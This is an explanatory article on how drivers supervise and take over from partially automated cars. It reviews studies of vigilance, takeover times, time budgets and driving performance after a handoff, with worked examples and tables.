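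The study's limits all bias it towards a reassuring result. The drivers had chosen to buy the system and to let researchers film them. Autopilot often got into difficulty at that time, so they had frequent practice at taking over and frequent reminders that it could fail. Studying the moments when drivers took over also tends to miss the moments when they should have but didn't, unless something bad followed. Serious crashes are too rare to reveal those missed takeovers in a study this size, because the owners drove on Autopilot for only about a thousandth of the distance Americans drive per road death.

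A larger collection of takeovers has the same strength and the same limitation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers in 99 car models. They excluded those in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In 65.6 percent of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. So most of these handoffs began because the driver saw a reason to intervene, not because the system disengaged on its own. The cars were running or being recorded by openpilot, software that enthusiasts install themselves, and these drivers may know the limits of their systems unusually well.

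NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* lent cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each instead of relying on owners. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both steering and speed control automated. They did other things at the wheel whether or not the automation was on. They responded to the cars' alerts, and the rate of crashes and near-crashes was not statistically related to use of the features. But the whole study recorded only 5 crashes, all minor, and 66 near-crashes, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in risk.

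### What changes over weeks of use

In a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Once they were used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, though a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. A half-hour session on a test track, or any test that ends on the first day, would miss a driver who starts to look away after a few weeks.

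Not every group of drivers becomes more distracted when using automation. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* compares two groups on ordinary roads. Drivers who owned their cars had 50 percent higher odds of doing another task when they used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together than when they drove without them, and 80 percent higher odds of doing a task that needed their eyes or hands. Drivers who had borrowed their cars were more likely to be distracted when driving manually. The foundation suggests that they may not have trusted the automation. The borrowed cars appear to be the same fleet that NHTSA lent out, so the two reassuring results probably count as one.

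Familiarity may also have benefits. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS strapped a giant pink teddy bear to the back of a car, had it pass people driving on a motorway, and asked them afterwards whether they had seen it. Level 2 automation improved awareness among drivers who were used to it and worsened it among those who were not, according to autoevolution's *Giant Pink Teddy Strapped on a Car Determines Situational Awareness in Drivers*. Drivers still learning the controls may be looking at the dashboard, while experienced users have attention to spare. The bear test measures whether they use that attention to watch the road, though only during a short drive as part of a study.

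People can also learn to satisfy the car's attention alerts without supervising the car any better. In a study that IIHS released in 2024, Mueller's group followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers set off nearly 3,900 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, and fewer warnings escalated after the first week. But as they learned the pattern, they also spent more of the time around the alerts looking away or doing something else.

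*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports similar problems in interviews with Tesla users. One driver recalls forgetting "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and shut the automation off. Another accidentally switched Autopilot off while trying to prove that his hands were on the wheel. Alerts based on pressure on the wheel can therefore annoy attentive drivers, and distracted drivers can prevent them by nudging the wheel without watching the road. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are a better check, but they would not have flagged the people who were looking at the inflatable car when they hit it.

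### Why the studies disagree

Reviewers have not settled whether drivers watch the road less when using partial automation. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* finds that drivers are less attentive and aware of the situation with partial (Level 2) automation than in manual driving. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed because some studies showed a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not.

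Length of exposure explains only part of this. The Volvo trial and NHTSA's both lasted four weeks, but only the Volvo drivers seem to have become less attentive. Time probably matters because it lets drivers learn how well the car drives. They will relax if they come to trust it, but may become more watchful if it keeps drifting towards the kerb.

That makes reliability the more important difference. The Volvo on the test track made almost no mistakes before the critical one, and the Virginia Tech system was reliable too. The Tesla owners in the MIT study had repeated reasons to watch their cars. If that is why they stayed vigilant, we can't assume drivers would be as vigilant in a car that needs help once a month. Nobody has directly shown that reliability explains the difference, because the studies also varied in their roads, drivers and measures. A proper test would change how often the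 same system fails and keep everything else the same.

Driver monitoring counteracts inattention, and it has changed since the early trials. The Virginia Tech drivers could watch a film without getting a warning from the car. A current car with a camera would interrupt them within seconds, so the 33 percent of time they spent looking away is probably too high for such a car. The test-track crashes are harder to discount because reminders had already kept those drivers watching the road.

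The choice of volunteers could bias the results in either direction. Employees of Google and Volvo may have trusted their employers' engineering more than the public would. People who install openpilot, or who let a university film them for months, may be more careful or more interested in the technology. Borrowers were wary of a car that wasn't theirs. None of these groups closely resembles people who buy an ordinary family car that happens to have automated steering and never read the manual.

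Even so, the evidence shows that some drivers keep watching the road when the car steers itself. In thousands of recorded takeovers, the driver saw trouble before the system disengaged. But keeping a driver's eyes on the road isn't enough to make her a dependable safeguard. The reassuring results also come largely from cars that needed help often, and carmakers are working hard to sell cars that need it less often.

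## How long does a driver need to take over?

A Level 3 car has to alert its driver early enough for her to put her book down, look up and act. In simulated emergencies, drivers take between two and three seconds on average to take over. When they don't need to hurry, a few take more than 20 seconds. Much of this difference comes from what drivers are asked to do and how researchers define taking over.

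### Inside the simulator

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, where a late response injures nobody. A participant sits at a steering wheel and pedals, often in the body of a real car, facing a projected motorway. She drives by hand for a few minutes to get used to the controls. Then the automation starts steering and controlling the speed, and the researchers give her another task, such as reading or a memory test. At a moment she can't predict, an alarm sounds because something is blocking her lane a few seconds ahead, often a pair of crashed cars. She brakes or changes lanes while sensors record the position of the wheel and pedals.

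The driver then repeats the drive with a different task or hazard. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), participants practise for two minutes and then face takeovers that combine two types of hazard with three levels of distraction. One distraction is a "2-back" test, in which the driver listens to a series of items and compares each with the one two places earlier. Repeating the drive lets researchers compare the same driver's responses under different conditions, but from the second alarm onwards she has a good idea of what is coming.

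### When does the clock stop?

Takeover time begins at the takeover request and, under the international standard ISO 21959, ends when manual driving starts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes two ways researchers define the start of manual driving. Some use the moment the driver is physically ready, for instance when she puts her hands on the wheel or presses a button to resume driving. Others use her first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way down.

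Suppose a driver puts her hands on the wheel 1.4 seconds after the alarm. She touches the brake at 2.0 seconds, presses it past the 10 percent mark at 2.3, and turns the wheel by 2 degrees at 3.1. These times are invented, but researchers use all four of the possible stopping points:

| Where the clock stops | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 1.4 s |
| Any input to the wheel or pedals | 2.0 s |
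| 2 degrees of steering or 10% brake | 2.3 s |
| 2 degrees of steering only | 3.1 s |

*Steering through Time* (2026) measures takeover time up to the driver's first observable input, including a press on the accelerator. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) measures it up to 2 degrees of steering and reports the first steering or braking input separately, as "reaction time". Two laboratories could therefore report takeover times a second apart for the same driver.

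The definition of takeover time can also change a study's conclusion. Liang and colleagues cite two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. A researcher who measured only this time might conclude that heavy traffic doesn't slow drivers down, even though they were still deciding what to do after they took the wheel. Liang and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the time until the driver's first conscious input.

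Level 2 cars on real roads often issue no takeover request from which to measure a driver's response time, so Wang and Zhou had to compare when the driver first braked or steered with when the system disengaged. The driver typically acted 0.08 seconds before disengagement. That interval partly reflects how each car's software decides when to switch off, so it isn't a reaction time.

### What 129 studies found

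The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Most studies tested several conditions, so together they yielded 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range comes from differences in the instructions drivers received. In an experiment with one of the shortest times, participants had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment with the longest time, drivers were given a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it.

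To find out what makes takeovers slower or faster, Zhang and colleagues first compared conditions within the same study, where other things were equal:

| What changed | Effect on average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
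| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight only | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | 4 or 5 |

Holding something slows a driver much more than having something to look at. Related work by the same group suggests this is because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing the alarm and working out what it means. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that tasks that occupy the eyes and mind lengthen takeover time, and that they lengthen it more if they occupy the hands too.

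Because practice makes people faster, the times measured in these studies may understate how long ordinary drivers need. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. A driver who has to take over once a month is more like a participant hearing the alarm for the first time, who takes about a second longer.

Age made no consistent difference to takeover time, even in studies that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. This is surprising because reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to, or may get less absorbed in other tasks. Liang and colleagues describe two studies with different results. In one, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61 seconds. In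 the other, heavier traffic added about a second for both groups, but age made no difference.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. The model gives an average of 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with an audible request, a visual task, free hands and no other traffic. Changing one condition at a time raises this to 2.71 seconds with a handheld device, 2.58 with other road users to consider, and 3.43 if the situation isn't urgent. The model uses the logarithm of takeover time, so these effects multiply when combined. By the model's coefficients, a driver holding a phone in traffic, with no urgency, would take 5.2 seconds on average, nearly twice the headline figure of 2.72.

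### Quick because they have to be

Urgency had the most consistent effect on takeover time. In an influential experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers at 120 km/h took an average of 2.10 seconds when they had a time budget of 5 seconds, and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. With budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, Wu and colleagues (2024) found averages of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. The longer times can't be due to a lack of ability, because an earlier alarm doesn't make drivers less able.

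Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern using a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala made about braking in ordinary cars, between being able to respond quickly and having a reason to. A driver with 15 seconds to take over may check her mirrors and shift into a better driving position before touching the controls, steps that a driver with 3 seconds skips. The second driver takes over faster because she is in more danger, and she may know less about the traffic around her when she acts. Her takeover time doesn't show how well she drives afterward.

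This distinction may also explain the results for age. If most people respond more slowly than they could, slightly slower reflexes may not affect their takeover times. The distinction may also help explain why drivers take over faster at Level 2 than at Level 3 (1.62 seconds against 2.15 in the model). Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road, but the experiments also tend to give them less time to take over.

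Short time budgets bias the averages in another way. If the car reaches the obstacle after 5 seconds, the study can't record a takeover time of 8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that studies left out participants who never responded, which makes the averages too low and omits the drivers safety engineers most need to know about.

### Takeovers with no deadline

Many handoffs, like the one before a motorway exit, involve no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied these non-urgent takeovers because most earlier research had focused on urgent ones. Their 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

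The drivers sat in a Jaguar fitted out as a simulator and travelled at 70 mph along a three-lane motorway in moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a computer-generated voice asked them to resume control or told them that the automation was available again. Each driver took over about a dozen times while watching the road and a dozen times while reading *National Geographic*. No obstacle ever appeared, and the researchers told the drivers to comply only when they felt safe doing so.

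*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson's thesis, gives the details:

| | Watching the road | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.98 s | 3.18 s |
| Median | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Longest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about a second and a half to the median takeover time, though part of that was the time it took to put the magazine down. The longest time came from a driver who had nothing to read. That driver may have been waiting for a better moment, as the instructions allowed, since difficulty getting back to driving would not easily explain the delay.

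The takeover times also have an unusual endpoint, the moment the driver pressed a button on a touchscreen in the centre console, so they include the time spent finding the button. They don't show when the driver first steered or braked, and someone facing a crashed lorry would surely grab the wheel sooner. So 25.7 seconds is a poor estimate of how long a driver needs in an emergency, but it does show how long a person may take when the request is gentle and there is no reason to hurry.

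The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' concern that designers would take a figure from emergency studies, such as 7 seconds, and apply it to routine handoffs. Drivers might then swerve or brake harshly when they could have taken over calmly. Swerving may be worth the risk to avoid a crash, but at a routine exit it endangers other people for no benefit.

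### Simulators and real cars

The Southampton group repeated the simulator experiment on real motorways. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) gave the same spoken requests to 12 drivers using Autopilot in a Tesla. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 in the simulator, and the longest was 15.4 seconds, compared with 25.7.

Real danger probably made the drivers quicker, but the two groups differed in other ways. The Tesla drivers had taken extra driver training and used driver-assistance systems before. They could switch the automation off with the brake, the steering wheel or a stalk beside it. They also had a safety driver next to them, and none of them was reading a magazine. The study can't show how quickly a distracted driver takes over on a real road.

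Eriksson and colleagues argue that simulators are still reliable for comparing one condition with another, citing a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times. But they sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before correlating them. Two sorted lists nearly always rise together, so the correlation is weaker support than it looks.

The gap is wider in Liang and colleagues' analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found mainly in simulators. The difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to the simulators, because the manufacturers' figures probably come largely from test drivers. Their job is to watch the automation and step in, so they can respond sooner than an owner who is reading a book. Google's professional test drivers averaged 0.84 seconds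 over 272 events, according to Eriksson and colleagues.

Cars can also give drivers far less notice than any of these experiments did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their systems. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, which is longer than either car allowed.

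### The slowest drivers set the risk

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second. Multiplying by the times above gives the distance it travels before the driver acts:

| Takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s, the average in the meta-analysis | 98 m |
| 10 s, which one earlier review thought an adequate time budget | 360 m |
| 25.7 s, the longest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 925 m |

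To give 10 seconds' notice of a wreck, the car has to recognise it from 360 metres away. It can much more easily give nearly a kilometre's notice of an exit, because the exit is on the map. Eriksson's thesis criticises earlier experiments for giving drivers so little warning of things like roadworks and merging lanes, which navigation services already have data on.

A car should allow more than the average takeover time, because many drivers are slower than average. Most takeover times are fairly short, but some are much longer. This shape fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. As a hypothetical example, suppose that takeover times follow this distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds.

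The logarithms then have a variance of ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) = 0.223, and so a standard deviation of 0.472. Their mean is ln 3 − 0.223/2 = 0.987. A time of 5 seconds has a logarithm of 1.609, which is (1.609 − 0.987)/0.472 = 1.32 standard deviations above the mean. About 9 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation for longer times gives:

| Takeover time longer than | Share of drivers | Out of 100,000 requests |
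|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9% | 9,400 |
| 7 s | 2% | 2,100 |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 270 |

If drivers had 5 seconds to take over, almost one in ten would not have touched the controls in that time, even though the mean takeover time is 3 seconds.

Even these numbers are too optimistic, because they leave out the time needed for the manoeuvre. Suppose the car gives 10 seconds' notice of a stationary wreck and keeps its speed until the driver acts. Braking hard from 130 km/h, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 81 metres, so she has to start within 7.75 seconds. About 1.2 percent of drivers would be too late, four times as many as in the table. If she brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, she needs 216 metres and has to start within 4 seconds, which one driver in five would fail to do.

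The mean barely reflects this danger. If every driver who takes longer than 10 seconds took twice as long, the mean would rise by only 0.03 seconds. A group can also be faster on average but less safe. For example, a second group with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds would be half a second quicker on average than the first, but 1 percent of its drivers would take longer than 10 seconds, almost four times the share in the first group.

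Excluding slow drivers makes the average look even better, although no one responds any faster. If researchers gave the first group 5 seconds to respond and excluded everyone who took longer, the recorded mean would fall from 3 seconds to about 2.65.

Average takeover times give some information about the slowest ones. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. Shortening the average by banning handheld phones would therefore probably help the slowest drivers too. But the researchers warn that crashes may come from times beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as when a driver has fallen asleep. In the illustrative distribution, that percentile is about 20 seconds. A sleeping driver might take much longer or never respond, and data from drivers who were awake can't be used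 to predict how often that will happen.

### Why one time budget doesn't suit everyone

Researchers have nevertheless looked for a single number. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, and they give three reasons for the disagreement.

The time drivers needed varied between experiments because the people and situations differed. Researchers also disagree about what makes a takeover successful. One study recommended 10 seconds as a compromise between safety and efficiency, while older participants in another preferred 45 seconds to 15 because it felt better. The right amount of time also depends on speed. One pair of researchers judged 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

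Liang and colleagues list nine experiments that compared several time budgets. In six of them, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, or at least that long. An experiment that tests only 4 and 7 seconds can show that 7 is better than 4, but not whether 12 would be better still.

Liang and colleagues propose that giving drivers more time to take over helps at first but eventually does harm, so that outcomes follow an inverted U. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. Results improve when drivers have more time than the takeover itself requires, because they can use the rest to understand the traffic and manoeuvre. Beyond some point, more time brings no further benefit, and outcomes slowly get worse. A driver alerted too early may look up, see an empty road, take the request for a false alarm and go back to her film.

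The rising half of this curve has much better support than the falling half. Liang and colleagues drew the curve from the literature without fitting it to measurements, and they call for experiments to test it. They judge outcomes by comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect safety to stay high after the peak. A budget that is somewhat too long might therefore annoy drivers without causing more crashes. Ignored requests would be more serious, but how often drivers would ignore an early request is not yet known.

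The review instead proposes setting a time budget for each handoff by predicting that driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. From ten of the experiments, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds in the recommended budgets. So on average, more than two-thirds of the recommended time is for what happens after drivers have started to steer or brake.

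## How well do people drive just after taking over?

Takeover time runs from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, when the car may still be heading for an obstacle. To regain control, the driver also has to slow down or steer around the obstacle, keep the car stable and avoid other road users. Takeover time can therefore be very short even when the driver responds badly, for example by grabbing the wheel after one second and swerving into an occupied lane.

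Researchers judge driving just after a takeover by how hard drivers brake or swerve, how steadily they keep their lane, whether they check their mirrors, and how close they come to other vehicles. Some also ask drivers to rate their own takeovers, as in the simulator experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025).

### Acting sooner but worse

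In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) recorded how soon drivers made their first input and what they did after it. The drivers, all BMW employees, worked on a visually demanding task in a moving simulator while the automation drove at 120 km/h. The researchers had told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal a crash in their lane, and an alarm sounded. Half of the drivers had 5 seconds' notice and half had 7. They could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane. A separate group drove the same road by hand and got no alarm.

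| Average | 5 seconds' notice | 7 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration here combines braking and swerving. Tyres on a dry road lose their grip at roughly 9 or 10 m/s², so a higher figure means the driver came closer to a skid.

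Drivers given 5 seconds' notice acted sooner than those given 7, but they checked their mirrors and blind spots less often and relied more on the brake. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers given 7 seconds waited about 0.8 seconds longer before acting, which left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, which didn't lead to collisions because the researchers had kept the middle lane clear.

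The difference in peak acceleration between 5 and 7 seconds could easily be chance, since one group had 15 drivers and the other had 13. Drivers who took over with 7 seconds' notice braked and swerved about twice as hard as people who were already driving by hand and had only 5 seconds. That difference is less likely to be chance, although the group driving by hand was even smaller. Those drivers were presumably watching the road rather than a tablet, so the gap reflects distraction as well as automation. But Level 3 cars are designed to let drivers turn their attention away from the road, so this is the right comparison for them.

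Liang and colleagues cite two other experiments in which giving drivers more time to take over led to steadier driving and fewer accidents.

### Forty seconds to settle

A driver may avoid a crash after taking over and still be steering poorly half a minute later. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied 37 drivers in a University of Leeds simulator, on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. The automation switched itself off after every six minutes on one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds on another. The researchers analysed the minute of manual driving after the first switch-off.

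For about 10 seconds after the handoff, drivers made few steering corrections. Then they made many more, and the car wandered more in its lane. Their steering didn't settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the handoff. This happened on both drives. When the automation had switched off because the driver looked away, the driver's gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds.

Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers need around 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control. A car at 70 mph travels 1.25 kilometres in that time. Forty seconds is much longer than the 5 to 15 seconds that researchers recommend allowing for a takeover, but a driver can probably avoid an obstacle well before her steering has settled. The drivers in this study met no obstacles in the minute after they took over.

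The experiment also didn't include a fully manual drive, so we don't know how much the same people would have wandered without automation. The researchers interpret the quiet first 10 seconds as a lag before drivers really took control, but the automation had left the car in the middle of its lane, and it may have taken a few seconds to drift far enough to need correcting.

Drivers did better overall after the regular switch-offs, and the researchers attributed this to the switch-offs being predictable. But the other switch-offs happened only when a driver was looking away, so distraction could explain the difference just as well as surprise. By the third switch-off of this kind, about half the drivers had worked out that they could keep the automation on by watching the road.

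### Relearning the feel of the steering

Steering is more sensitive at high speed. A turn of the wheel that barely moves a car sideways in a car park would send it across a motorway lane. So if a driver hands over control in slow traffic and takes it back at 70 mph, the car will respond more sharply to the wheel than when she last steered it.

In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested this in a real car at Stanford University. Each of the 22 drivers steered through a 15-second course with a straight section and then a lane change, and the car then steered itself back to the start, according to Kubota (2016). After four ordinary runs, the researchers altered the steering for ten runs and then restored it for six.

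In her doctoral thesis, Russell (2015), in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, describes what appear to be the same experiments in more detail. Ten of the drivers had a change in the steering ratio, which is how many degrees the driver must turn the steering wheel to turn the road wheels by one degree. It went from 15 to 2. For a car with neutral handling, the rate at which the car turns for a given angle of the steering wheel is proportional to

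speed ÷ steering ratio.

Cutting the ratio from 15 to 2 therefore makes the car 7.5 times as responsive. Speeding up from 9 mph to about 67 mph would have the same effect. The car actually stayed at about 18 mph, which made the test much safer.

On the first run with sensitive steering, the drivers moved the wheel back and forth far more than before, and a measure of how jerkily the car turned rose by about 400 percent. Harbott told Popular Science (*New study*) that they tended to overshoot the first big manoeuvre and then had to correct it. By the tenth run, they were steering as smoothly, or nearly as smoothly, as before the change. When the normal steering came back, they turned the wheel too little at first because they had got used to the sensitive version.

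The researchers had warned the drivers about each change, and the drivers could try the wheel on the straight before the lane change. The wobble still occurred, though nobody left the course. Kubota reports the team's explanation that a person can know about a change while the part of the brain that controls movement still has to learn it by experience.

The other 12 drivers had much heavier steering, as if the power assistance had failed. They needed roughly twice the effort but hardly changed how far or how fast they turned the wheel. Drivers seem to remember how far to turn the wheel for a given manoeuvre, and push harder if they have to.

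*Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* (Mole, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator experiment in which twenty people watched the car steer itself round a bend for 10 to 12 seconds and then took over. The researchers made the ground appear to move past 50 percent faster or slower. The car's real speed never changed, so the experiment leaves open whether a driver could adjust in advance by watching the scenery speed up.

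When people saw the false speed while they were steering, they turned too much or too little, as expected. When they saw it only while the car was steering, they took over without any clear error. This suggests that they had not adjusted to the speed they saw. If so, a driver whose car really had sped up would take over with her steering still set for the old speed. Mole and colleagues consider whether people did adjust and then readjusted almost instantly, but think it unlikely because these steering errors normally take a few seconds to develop. People also watched a bare simulated field for only ten seconds, whereas a driver on a real motorway might watch the road for half an hour.

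A 7.5-fold change is extreme. By the same formula, a car that speeds up from 30 to 70 mph becomes about 2.3 times as responsive. The woman on the motorway switched her automation on at cruising speed, so the steering will feel much the same when she meets the blocked lane. But the burst tyre changes how the car responds to the wheel at the moment she takes over.

### Gaps that keep closing

All of these experiments took place in simulators or on a closed course, and in most of them a signal prompted the driver to take over. On real roads, drivers start most takeovers themselves, according to research cited in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes an earlier collection of 739 such takeovers by eight Tesla drivers and eight Cadillac drivers.

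The 16,446 takeovers that Wang and Zhou assembled give a much broader view. Each 20-second recording is centered on the moment the automation disengaged and combines video of the road with the car's speed, the driver's steering and pedal use, and the distance to the vehicle ahead. In about two-thirds of the clips, the carmaker's own system was driving and openpilot was only recording.

Reviewers selected 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the same lane or behind the same vehicle. Most drivers who braked or steered began before the system disengaged. The researchers measured time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) to see whether acting early was enough.

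Suppose a woman's car is doing 30 metres a second and is 50 metres behind a lorry doing 20. The gap is closing at 10 metres a second, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. If she does nothing for a second, the gap falls to 40 metres and the time to collision to 4 seconds. Suppose instead that she takes over straight away and brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, while the lorry keeps its speed:

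| Time since she began braking | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.0 m | 10.0 m/s | 5.0 s |
| 1 s | 40.8 m | 8.5 m/s | 4.8 s |
| 2 s | 33.0 m | 7.0 m/s | 4.7 s |
| 3 s | 26.8 m | 5.5 m/s | 4.9 s |
| 4 s | 22.0 m | 4.0 m/s | 5.5 s |
| 5 s | 18.8 m | 2.5 m/s | 7.5 s |

The driver never gets closer than about 17 metres to the lorry, but her time to collision keeps falling for two seconds after she starts to brake. It rises only once her deceleration exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. At the start, that threshold is 10²/50 = 2 m/s², twice the deceleration she needs to avoid hitting the lorry.

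Wang and Zhou found the same pattern on the road. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. That figure comes from a curve averaged over many takeovers and is not a reaction time.

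The 78.5 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because much of it follows from arithmetic. If a car is closing steadily on the one ahead, the time to collision falls by one second every second until the braking takes effect. It will therefore usually be lowest after the takeover, however well the driver responds. When the researchers included takeovers where the gap had already stopped closing, the proportion fell to 62.5 percent.

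Most of these takeovers were also far from emergencies. The median lowest time to collision was 12.8 seconds before disengagement and 8.7 seconds after it, which still leaves plenty of time. Drivers generally braked harder than they would have needed to if the vehicle ahead had kept its speed. In the 2,031 cases where the driver was closing on the vehicle ahead, the researchers estimate that half of the drivers stopped closing or returned to their earlier time to collision within about 2.1 seconds, and about three-quarters did within five. These estimates are uncertain because the recording lost track of the vehicle ahead in 772 of the cases, and this may have happened more often in some kinds of traffic.

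The recordings can't show whether automation made any of this worse. That would require a matched group of people driving by hand in similar traffic, who might have braked earlier or might have let the gap shrink just as far. The recordings also can't show what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on. Many of the drivers are volunteers who fitted a recording kit to their cars, and some contributed far more clips than others. The drivers were also supposed to be supervising the car, so their driving is weak evidence of how well someone would drive just after putting down a book.

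### How drivers judge how hard to brake

A driver can see the lorry getting bigger, which psychologists call looming, but she can't see the time to collision. The lorry's image grows faster, relative to its current size, when the gap is short or closing quickly. Wang and Zhou measure looming as the closing speed divided by the gap, which is 1 divided by the time to collision. At the start of the example it is 10/50 = 0.2 per second, so the lorry's image is growing by about 20 percent a second.

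They fitted a formula for braking to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds:

braking = 3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^−0.22 × looming,

where *v* is the car's speed in metres a second and *s* is the gap in metres. The formula also includes a delay of about a third of a second. At the same speed and gap, twice as much looming means twice as much braking. Drivers also brake harder for the same looming when they are going faster. For the woman behind the lorry, the formula gives about 3.4 m/s², more than twice the gentle braking in the table and enough to make her time to collision start rising.

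The researchers tested the formula on drivers whose data they hadn't used to fit it. Given the actual movements of the vehicle ahead, the formula predicted the gap over five seconds with a typical error of 1.34 metres. This suggests that after taking over, people brake in a fairly orderly way that depends on how urgent the situation is. It doesn't prove that they respond to looming, because another formula that doesn't use looming in this way did almost equally well.

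The formula may also help explain why drivers take over. The researchers compared the automation's driving with how the formula predicted a person would have driven the second before. When the automation let the vehicle ahead loom more than predicted, the driver was more likely to take over. Each 0.01 per second of looming above the prediction was associated with about 20 percent higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second. Adding this measure improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, because closing speed and looming already provided most of the same information.

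A small share of the takeovers came much closer to a collision. Of the 3,662 with a usable measurement, 142 (about 4 percent) had a time to collision of less than 2 seconds at some point in the five seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers selected for low safety margins, unusual movement or a strong reaction from the driver. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 17 percent of those the driver braked at more than 5 m/s². In one case, the carmaker's system kept the car at a nearly constant speed for much of the approach and slowed it only late, and the driver then braked sharply.

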